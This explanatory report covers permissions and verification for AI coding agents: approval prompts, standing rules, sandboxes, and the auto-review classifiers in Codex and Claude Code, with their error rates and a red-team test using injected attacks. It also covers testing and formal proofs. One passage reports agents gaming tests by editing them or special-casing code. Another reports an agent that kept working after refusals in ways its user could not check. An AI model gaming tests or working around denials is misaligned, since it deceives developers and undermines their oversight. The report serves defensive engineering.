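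|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | Anything the user recognises as wrong | Danger that the prompt doesn't show or a tired user overlooks | Constant interruptions |
| Standing rules | Any command that matches a "never" rule | A differently written command with the same effect | Predicting what the agent will need |
| Sandbox | Effects outside the permitted area | Damage inside that area | Configuring each new tool or connection |
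| Automated approval | Risky actions that no rule foresaw | Actions that the second model misjudges | Extra computing, and some harmless actions blocked |

A working sandbox limits the damage even if nobody recognises that a command is dangerous. The other arrangements depend on a person or a model judging correctly, either in advance or when the command comes up. Most products combine several of these arrangements.

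### How developers answer permission prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission prompts, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think this is probably an underestimate because people were describing their own behaviour.

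In the survey, 77% of practitioners looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. Many also had firm limits; 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never grant it full administrator rights. But a person clicking through dozens of prompts may approve something they ruled out in a survey.

Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, so plans may be a better place to ask for a decision. The hotel's agent could state in its plan that it will delete test bookings from the staging database and nothing else. The developer could decide once whether to allow this, and the program could then limit the agent to those deletions.

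Refusing a request can also be ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking but went on working, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. The researchers recommend that tools let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach. The hotel's developer might want the agent to find a gentler way to clear the test bookings, or she might want it to leave all bookings alone, and she can't specify which by pressing a button labelled "deny".

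Better approval prompts can help people notice danger. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent doing office work. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user lets the agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, and the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows the agent built the file from raw invoices.

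| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

The advantage of the summary over the log may be due to chance. The more detailed prompts also made people slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. At 33 seconds each, 100 decisions with these prompts take 55 minutes, compared with 27 minutes with the short descriptions. The detailed prompts are therefore practical only if a developer sees few of them.

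Even seeing the exact command may not be enough to judge whether it is safe. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that "make clean" can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because its effect depends on instructions stored in the project. They reduced harm by running each command in a sandbox that could undo it, then showing its effects to the model that decided whether to keep them.

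### Do people set useful rules in advance?

Standing rules save time only if they settle whether the agent may act without asking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

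One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the user, including all seven that the user had not requested. People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

People who set their own rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on everything and 54% in the group with the model. Only the difference between 40% and 60% was statistically reliable. The rules were weak because 114 of the 140 were set to "ask". People usually agreed when the assistant asked, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. A "never" rule for private data would have blocked two unrequested actions without stopping anything useful, but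 23 of the 35 people chose "ask".

Setting rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 11 but did not reliably save time once setup time was included. People felt equally in control in all three groups, so feeling in control is a poor sign that a permission system works.

The experiment also shows a weakness of automated review. The model flagged every unrequested action, but people still approved 46% of them. Flagging a questionable action protects a user only if the program blocks it or the person checks it carefully.

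Some of these approvals were reasonable, because an unrequested action isn't necessarily harmful. For example, all the participants with their own rules who were asked about a phone call to confirm the flight agreed to it. The participants also had nothing real at stake, and Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules only, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. Developers might write better rules for their own tools.

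Many developers' rules are too broad, however. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Most of these rules allowed either every command or any command that starts with the name of a programming language, such as Python. The second kind is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. The users probably wanted fewer prompts about harmless scripts.

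"Never" rules are more dependable than instructions. If a user of Claude Code's auto mode types "don't push", the second model should block attempts to send code to GitHub, but that instruction can get lost in a long conversation. A rule in the settings file doesn't get lost, and it applies even when the user has turned off permission prompts. Anthropic's current manual recommends such a rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee. But the rules match commands as written, so one that forbids a particular deletion command may not stop a script that deletes the same files.

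### An agent that learns when to ask

A developer's preferences may also change as she gets to know an agent. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones to constant questions.

Hedwig separates firm limits from preferences. If a developer writes that the agent must never change the production settings, the program enforces this whatever the language model proposes. For other actions, a small statistical model calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones. Depending on the score, the program allows the action, allows it with a note for later inspection, or asks the developer. It asks less often in parts of the project where the developer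 has approved actions, and more often where the developer has refused them.

In one test, Hedwig made 11 changes for an invented developer with a cautious history. Another AI model judged that four of the changes needed a check-in. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For an invented developer who preferred few interruptions, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. The test shows how the design works, but 11 changes and no real users are not enough to show whether it makes developers safer.

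Salerno and colleagues warn that people may approve repeated requests because they are tired or in a hurry, so a program that learns from approvals shouldn't treat every click as a lasting preference. If a developer approves 20 changes on Friday evening without reading them, Hedwig might ask her fewer questions on Monday. Her firm limits are safer because she states them deliberately.

### Codex starts with a sandbox

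Whether Codex has to ask depends mostly on where an action takes effect. In the usual setup described in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder, but has no internet access. It asks before it changes anything outside the folder or uses the network. It also can't write to the folder that holds the project's Git history, the part of the project that it was most important to keep Craig's agent from deleting.

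| Codex mode | What runs without approval | Who decides on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Reading files and answering questions | The user |
| Ask for approval | Edits and commands in the project folder, without internet | The user |
| Auto-review | The same as in "Ask for approval" | A second model |
| Full access | Everything, with no sandbox | Nobody |

OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls auto-review mode, which users have to enable, "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same size. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks.

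The sandbox greatly reduces the number of actions that need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The second model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In "Ask for approval" mode, the user would have seen 720 prompts instead of three.

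That sample doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In a separate test with artificial cases, the second model refused 90.3% of the actions in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. It also never examines actions inside the sandbox, so Codex could ruin a day's unsaved work in the project folder without triggering a review.

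### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode relies more on judging each action than on a boundary. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan, and users had to switch it on. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Anthropic's manual now lists it as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can still switch to manual mode or add a sandbox.

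As first published in Anthropic's engineering post, auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately. So do actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode sets aside the broad rules that would let any program run.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control.
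- The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands, internet requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also does not receive tool results, such as the text of a web page, so hostile instructions in those results can't reach it directly. A separate check scans the results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

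With so much left out, the classifier may not have enough information to determine whether an agent that asks to cancel job 123 looked the number up or invented it. But when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at recognising actions that went too far. Anthropic has since added the project's standing instructions to the classifier's input. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the program also informs the classifier whether there is any.

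The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check leans towards blocking, and whatever it flags goes to a slower stage that reasons about the action. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the slower stage added, the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones, which Anthropic accepted in order to interrupt far less often.

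By default, the classifier blocks actions such as changing a production database, discarding uncommitted work and merging a pull request that no person has approved. It also blocks the agent from deleting stored data that the agent did not create and the user did not name, which is the kind of deletion that happened at PocketOS. It normally lets the agent send code to the project's main branch, so a developer who wants to approve that herself needs to add an "ask" rule.

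When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code starts showing the user permission prompts again. Approving the next prompt returns the session to auto mode. Because people approve prompts so readily, the return of prompts protects the user only if she treats it as a sign that something may be wrong.

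Companies that use auto mode still add their own limits. Anthropic's customer stories in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describe engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who forbid some dangerous deletions. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these satisfied customers, so their stories show how people use auto mode but don't measure how often it fails.

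### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic also compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. Each tester saw one planted dangerous command, which could not run because Anthropic changed only the text on the screen. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers blocked fewer commands as they saw more prompts, but the classifier's blocking rate did not change. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers blocked six that it let through. It missed 116 commands in total, so adding the testers' decisions would have caught about one in 20 of its misses.

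This is strong evidence that people who click through frequent prompts catch very little, but weaker evidence about developers protecting their own work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval wouldn't have harmed them. They knew somebody was evaluating them, but not on what, and may have concentrated on the coding task. A developer who sees a command that would delete her customers' records has much more reason to stop.

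The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than an agent's real mistakes. They were clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes often look like reasonable steps towards the user's goal. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it gives no false positive rate for this test. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily, but the human figure probably depends on the conditions. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompts, but half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to expect trouble. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real work.

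Anthropic also had another model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

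Anthropic also arranged for an outside tester, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, to test the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some attacks in the second test were new to Anthropic, so it had not simply adjusted the classifier to each known case. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's usual mistakes, so the 7% isn't a miss rate for ordinary work.

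### What the error rates mean for 1,000 actions

Suppose the hotel's agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are dangerous. At the 17% false negative rate from March 2026, the classifier would on average block about four of the five and let about one through. At the 0.4% false positive rate, it would also block about four of the 995 harmless actions. The developer would have about eight blocked actions to review, about half of them dangerous, instead of 1,000.

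She could still lose data. If each of the five dangerous actions independently has a 17% chance of getting through, there is a 61% chance that at least one will. One dangerous action may be enough to delete a database, so she also needs a way to limit or undo the damage.

The proportion of correct blocks depends on how often the agent does something dangerous. If only one of the 1,000 actions is dangerous, the classifier still blocks about four harmless ones, and fewer than one block in five is correct. The developer may then start to see every block as a mistake, even though the classifier's error rates haven't changed.

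These calculations are only illustrations, because the rates come from different datasets. The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, which Anthropic's staff had refused or somebody had later flagged. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, whose projects may differ from a hotel's. The August study's 11% miss rate comes from planted commands. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since March, and the figure of five dangerous actions in 1,000 is invented. A team that wants its own estimate would have to record what its agents try to do and check both the blocked actions and a sample of the approved ones.

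### A permission plan for the booking system

The hotel's developer can combine all four arrangements. She wants the agent to work without interruption on anything she can easily undo, and she wants to make the important decisions herself.

| Action | Who or what decides |
|---|---|
| Read and edit project files, run tests on invented bookings | The sandbox allows it |
| Download packages the project already uses, open a pull request | A second model |
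| Send code to the main branch, add a new package, delete staging data, email anyone | The developer |
| Change production data, delete backups, change its own permissions | Nobody, because the agent has no access |

Codex users can save some of these limits in a named profile for the project, as OpenAI's *Permissions* explains. Claude Code users can put the rules in a settings file. Either way, the developer should try a few forbidden actions on harmless test files before relying on the limits.

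**Credentials.** The agent gets its own account instead of using the developer's. Its GitHub token works only for the booking system's code and expires at the end of the day. The agent can use the token to open pull requests but not to change the project's settings. The developer checks which systems the token can reach and what the agent can do with it there.

She also removes old passwords and tokens from the project folder. This matters even in auto mode, which by default lets Claude Code read a project's file of passwords and use them with the services they belong to. Codex's server version protects passwords better. It can use them while setting up the project, but removes them before the agent starts work.

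**Production.** The agent works with a test database of invented guests. If it needs to investigate a fault in the live system, the developer gives it a recent copy of the live database with the guests' names and contact details removed. When a live record needs repair, the agent writes a script and tests it on the copy. The developer then reads the script, backs up the live database and runs the script herself, using a password that expires after an hour. This is slower than letting the agent make the repair, but she should rarely need to make one.

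The hosting company backs up the live database every hour to a separate account that the agent's credentials can't access. If something destroys the database, the hotel loses at most about an hour of bookings. With nightly backups, it could lose a day's bookings. The project's Git history also goes to GitHub, where the agent can't delete the main branch.

Once a month, the developer restores a backup to an empty database and looks up a few bookings to check that it works. The healthcare operator in the study by Ferris and Bonilla discovered that a message saying the backup has finished isn't enough to show this.

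The developer reserves detailed prompts for actions that she can't easily undo. A prompt to approve clearing old test bookings might read: "Permanently delete 412 bookings from staging. You asked to remove test bookings. 37 of these have real guests' email addresses. The last backup was at 10:00 today." The guests' addresses would show her at once that something was wrong. The program should take these numbers from the database, not from the agent's description, which may contain the same mistake as the command.

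Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend showing whether an action can be undone and how. Where possible, the developer can make the action reversible so that the agent doesn't need to ask. For example, the database could hide deleted bookings for 48 hours before removing them, which gives the hotel's staff enough time to notice a missing booking.

**Logs.** A separate system that the agent can't edit records each command, the account it used, its result, and whether a rule, a model or a person allowed it. In the Chalmers-led survey, 58% of respondents wanted permanent records of this kind. After an accident, the developer can use the log to find out what happened without relying on the agent's explanation.

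She can also use it to improve the plan. If she has approved the same harmless test command 50 times, she can add a rule that allows only that command. If the classifier keeps blocking something the agent needs, she can change the task or grant the access for a day. If the agent has repeatedly tried to reach production, she can look for the instruction or leftover password that is causing this.

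## What can tests show about an agent's work?

Permissions and sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do while it works, but they don't stop it from writing incorrect code. Developers mostly rely on tests to check the code. A passing test shows only that the code gave the expected result for the inputs in that test. The code may still fail on other inputs, and the expected result itself may be wrong.

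### A discount that passes three tests

Suppose the hotel's developer asks for a function that calculates the price of a stay. Guests who stay a week or longer get 10% off, and any guest can pay with a gift voucher. The agent writes this:

```python
def stay_total(nights, rate, voucher):
    total = nights * rate
    if nights >= 7:
        total = total * 0.9
    return total - voucher
```

It also writes three unit tests. A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself, usually a single function.

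| Nights | Rate per night | Voucher | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $100 | none | $200 |
| 7 | $100 | none | $630 |
| 3 | $100 | $50 | $250 |

All three tests pass. But if a guest books one night at $80 and enters a $100 voucher, the function returns minus $20, and the hotel may end up paying the guest to stay. None of the tests covers a voucher worth more than the booking.

The developer could add a test for this case, but only after thinking of it. A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs, so nobody has to think of the particular case. Here the rule could be that the total is never below zero and never above the full price. In Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, it looks like this:

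```python
@given(nights=integers(1, 30), rate=integers(50, 300), voucher=integers(0, 500))
def test_total_in_range(nights, rate, voucher):
    assert 0 <= stay_total(nights, rate, voucher) <= nights * rate
```

About one in 22 possible combinations breaks the rule. If the library drew 100 of them evenly at random, it would find at least one failure about 99% of the time. Once it finds a failure, it searches for a simpler case that also fails, such as one night at $50 with a $51 voucher, which is easier to understand than three nights at $137 with a $468 voucher. The fix is to return zero whenever the voucher exceeds the price.

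Property-based tests can miss mistakes too. If only one combination in 10,000 broke the rule, 100 random draws would find it about 1% of the time. The rule may also be too loose. If the agent had started the discount at eight nights instead of seven, every total would still be between zero and the full price, and only the unit test for seven nights would catch the mistake.

Once the developer has fixed the voucher bug, she keeps the failing case as a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not come back. Such tests are especially useful with agents, because a later session may rewrite the function without any record of why the limit is there.

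She also needs an integration test, which runs several parts of the system together. If the function returns a price in dollars but the payment service expects cents, both can pass their own unit tests, and the hotel will charge $6.30 for a week that costs $630.

Agents can help find the general rules. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe an agent that infers what should always be true of a program, then writes property-based tests to check it. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages. The researchers validated the findings extensively by hand before reporting them, because an agent can infer a rule that the program was never meant to follow.

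### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

Suppose the agent had misunderstood "a week or longer" and counted both the day of arrival and the day of departure. A six-night stay would then count as seven days and get the discount. If the agent also wrote a test that expected six nights at $100 a night to cost $540, the test would pass because it contained the same mistake as the code. Running the test again wouldn't reveal the mistake, and neither would a property-based test that the agent based on the same reading.

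This situation is common because, as Wang and colleagues note, developers rarely write tests before giving an AI tool a task. The tests usually come with the code, and the developer then has to check whether they express what she wanted, so she reads tests instead of some of the code.

Faulty code can also make the tests worse. Ferris and Bonilla cite research by Huang and colleagues, who found that when a model's prompt contains incorrect code, the tests it writes are substantially less accurate and find fewer bugs. An agent that tests its own finished work has the code it just wrote in its prompt, so it may mistake what the code does for what the code should do.

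An experiment by Anthropic suggests that telling a model the intended rule helps it find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the company gave its model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of older software containing 21 known logic bugs, cases in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Without being told the rule, the model found 11 of the bugs in three attempts at each. When the researchers supplied the rule, it found 20.

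The comparison somewhat overstates how much stating the rules helps. The researchers supplied the exact rule that each bug broke, which hinted at where to look, and a developer who doesn't know about a bug can't give that hint. Recent models had also seen many of the older bugs in training, but the same model worked on the same bugs in both conditions, so memory alone doesn't easily explain the difference. Newer models are getting better at working out the rules themselves. With the code alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised from memory, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

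### Passing the tests without doing the work

If a developer tells an agent to make all the tests pass, the agent can repair the code, but it can also weaken or delete a test, or write code that gives the right answers only for the tested inputs. A function that returned $200, $630 and $250 for the three stays in the table, and wrong amounts for all others, would pass every unit test.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models take such shortcuts. The researchers changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task description, so an agent could pass only by putting the tests ahead of the task. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some models edited the tests, while others added special cases to the code.

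That figure doesn't apply to ordinary work, where the tests and the request usually agree and an honest solution can pass. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so the result is useful as a warning about this kind of failure, but not as an estimate of how often current agents cheat. The remedies the researchers tried are still relevant. Cheating fell almost to zero when the agent could not see the tests. When it could read the tests but not change them, it could no longer pass by editing them, though it could still write code just to fit them.

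An agent can't learn from failures on hidden tests, because it doesn't see them. A team can therefore let the agent run most of the tests while it works and hide a few for the final check. Property-based tests also make it harder for the agent to write special cases for the test inputs, since those inputs change with each run.

### Making the tests independent

The developer can decide the most important expected results before the agent starts. For the discount, she needs only a few lines: six nights at $100 cost $600, seven cost $630, and a voucher can reduce the price to zero but not below. The six-night case would expose the misunderstanding about what counts as a week, because the expected price comes from her and not from the agent's reading of her request.

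She then has to stop the agent from changing those answers. If the agent can edit the folder that holds the tests, a rule against changing them in its standing instructions doesn't prevent it from doing so. It is safer to keep the approved tests where the agent cannot edit them, and have continuous integration run that copy. The agent can still propose a change to a test when the hotel's rules change, but a person has to approve it.

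Another agent can write more tests from the request, without seeing the code or the first agent's conversation. This removes one way for a mistake to spread, but the two agents still aren't fully independent, because both may read an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Ferris and Bonilla studied a healthcare platform whose reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, and they note that the reviewing agents may have shared its blind spots.

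The platform's operator said, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." To check the tests, her project recreated particular failures and confirmed that the tests caught them. Mutation testing does something similar automatically by making small changes to the code and running the tests after each one. If a tool changes the 7 in the discount function to a 6, the three original tests still pass, so they don't check the boundary between six nights and seven. The developer's six-night test would fail, catching the change.

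Finally, someone should use the feature. A hotel employee could book a week on the staging copy, enter a voucher, change the dates and pay. She might notice that the page shows the discount only after payment, or that changing the dates removes the voucher. No test will catch these problems if nobody has written down what the page should do. But a person can try only a few cases, and can't see from the page whether the system has stored the right records.

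### From passing tests to a safe release

Tests written for a feature seldom cover what an attacker might do with it, so many teams also run security scanners. These look for known kinds of weakness, outdated packages with published flaws, and passwords left in the code. AI models can now find less familiar flaws, but someone has to sort through the results.

Checking an agent's findings can take a lot of work. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, of which outside security firms reviewed 1,900. About 91% of those reviewed were real, but they were unlikely to be a random sample, so the rest may be less accurate.

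The model was much worse at judging how serious a flaw was. Among 27 published flaws with official identifiers, its rating differed from the final one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of them. Only one of its eight "Critical" ratings held up. To exploit one of the other seven flaws, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential. A team should therefore not rely on an AI scanner's severity ratings alone when deciding which findings to investigate first.

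Continuous integration (CI) can make these checks compulsory by blocking a merge until they pass. The rules should name every required check and treat a missing result as a failure, so that a check can't stop running unnoticed, as one did on the healthcare platform. Changes to the CI settings need a person's approval, because an agent could otherwise pass by removing the rule that blocks it.

Even good checks miss faults, so a team can release a new version to a few users first. Suppose a hotel chain takes 10,000 bookings a day and the new version gets one booking in 100 wrong. If the chain sends 5% of bookings to the new version, about five guests are affected on the first day instead of 100. With 500 bookings, the fault has a more than 99% chance of occurring at least once.

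A staged release helps a single small hotel less. At ten bookings a day, the hotel would need about a month to reach the 300 bookings that give a 95% chance of encountering the same fault, even if every guest used the new version. It would do better to have its staff make unusual bookings on the staging copy, and to release on a quiet weekday when the developer is available.

Someone also has to notice a fault when it occurs. Monitoring means checking the live system automatically, and the checks should cover outcomes the hotel cares about. An alarm for server errors wouldn't go off for a negative price, because the program runs normally while it calculates one. The hotel could instead compare each day's payments with its bookings and alert the developer to any total below zero.

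Monitors need limits on what they can do, or a false alarm can set off harmful repairs, as it did at the healthcare practice. A monitor at the hotel might be allowed to roll back to the old version once and then alert the developer, but not to keep trying repairs.

The developer also needs to rehearse a rollback. She can install the new version on staging, make some bookings, go back to the old version and check that those bookings still open. If the new version stores vouchers in a format that the old one can't read, she will find out before any guest is affected. She will also learn how long a rollback takes. A rollback won't refund a guest who has paid the wrong amount, so she also needs a way to find and correct the affected bookings.

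### What a proof adds

All these checks examine only some of the things a program might do. Formal verification can cover all of them, using a machine-checked mathematical proof that code meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what the code should do. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a test can show that something exists, such as an input that causes a failure, while a proof can show that something is true in every case.

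The rule for the discount function can serve as a specification. For every stay of at least one night and every non-negative rate and voucher, the total must be between zero and the full price. The repaired function returns the larger of zero and the discounted price minus the voucher, so the result can't be below zero. It can't exceed the full price, because neither the discount nor the voucher can raise the price. This argument covers every allowed input, including those that a million random tests would miss.

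The proof for a real program can be enormous, and people used to need years to write one. Experts spent years on the proof for the seL4 microkernel, a small operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. In some cases, AI has greatly reduced the time and money required. Inc. Russia reports that a tool based on AI models verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months.

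An AI model can write a proof that code is correct without anyone having to trust the model, because a separate program, the proof checker, examines each step and rejects the proof if a step doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, since it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense when the checker will reject it. He would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code.

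### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) presents the largest demonstration so far, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification.

The libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Fuzzing can't try every possible input. A ten-byte file has about a million billion billion possible contents, and these programs accept files of many megabytes.

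Anthropic and Theorem turned the existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude wrote the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes data into a library. For each one, the proof shows that the compiled program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A checker called Rocq confirmed the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

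Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude produced about 180 million lines of proof. Nobody could review that much by hand, but Rocq checks the proofs, so people can concentrate on the specification and the assumptions behind it.

The attempt to prove that the programs couldn't crash also revealed bugs that could crash them. RBC-Ukraine describes a fault in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, conditions that ordinary fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Claude patched the bugs it found and wrote proofs for the corrected programs, so some of the guarantees apply to the patched version and not to the one people had already installed.

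The guarantees are also narrow. An image decoder could pass with a proof that it never crashes and still turn every picture upside down. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V, an open processor design. They don't cover library code that the entry points never reach. Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last.

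Anything outside the proof can still fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a data compression library. jmason.ie reports that the program's own code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, which is impressive support for verification. The fuzzing did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime of Lean, the language the program was written in, and could make the runtime write past the end of a block of memory.

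### Is it the right specification?

A proof checker can't know what the customer wanted. The rule for the discount function requires a total between zero and the full price, and this function satisfies it:

```python
def stay_total(nights, rate, voucher):
    return 0
```

An agent could prove the code correct even if it let every guest stay free. The specification also has to include the normal price, the discount from the seventh night and the effect of a voucher. If the developer also lets an agent write the specification, the agent's misunderstanding of "a week" can end up in the code, the specification and the proof, and the checker will accept all three.

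Such errors are common in AI-written specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the statements, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. Having another AI check the meaning helps only partly. In a study of program specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

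One of their examples shows how a false statement can get a valid proof. A system had to translate the claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The claim is false, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x, or 45. But the system's translation required x to be a whole number, and no whole number gives 3^x = 5. The translated claim can therefore be proved, because in logic anything follows from an impossible condition. The same could happen at the hotel if a specification applied only to stays with a negative number of nights.

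A proof can also be about the wrong program. Some methods have an AI model rewrite the code in a mathematical language and then prove things about the rewritten version. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude for such a version of Etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines in agreement, it returned more or less the textbook version of the method Etcd uses. This passed the formal checks but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by working on the compiled program, although they still had to trust their models of the processor and Linux.

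Proofs still have an advantage despite these weaknesses, because a page of specification is easier to judge than 600,000 lines of proof or every path through a large program. But the reader has to know the business as well as the notation. The founders of Proofcraft, a verification company, warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia.

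Keles recommends dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and naming the proven properties instead. He also points out that parts of a program close to its users, such as the layout of a page, have no exact definition of correctness. The hotel's developer could reasonably ask for a proof that no guest can cancel another guest's booking, or that two parties never get the same room on the same night. She would still need a person to find out whether guests understand the cancellation page.

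She can test a specification much as she tests her tests, by looking for a bad program that satisfies it. If a program could give rooms away for free and still satisfy the specification, the specification is missing a requirement. The hotel's manager can help even if he can't read code, because he knows which outcomes would be absurd.
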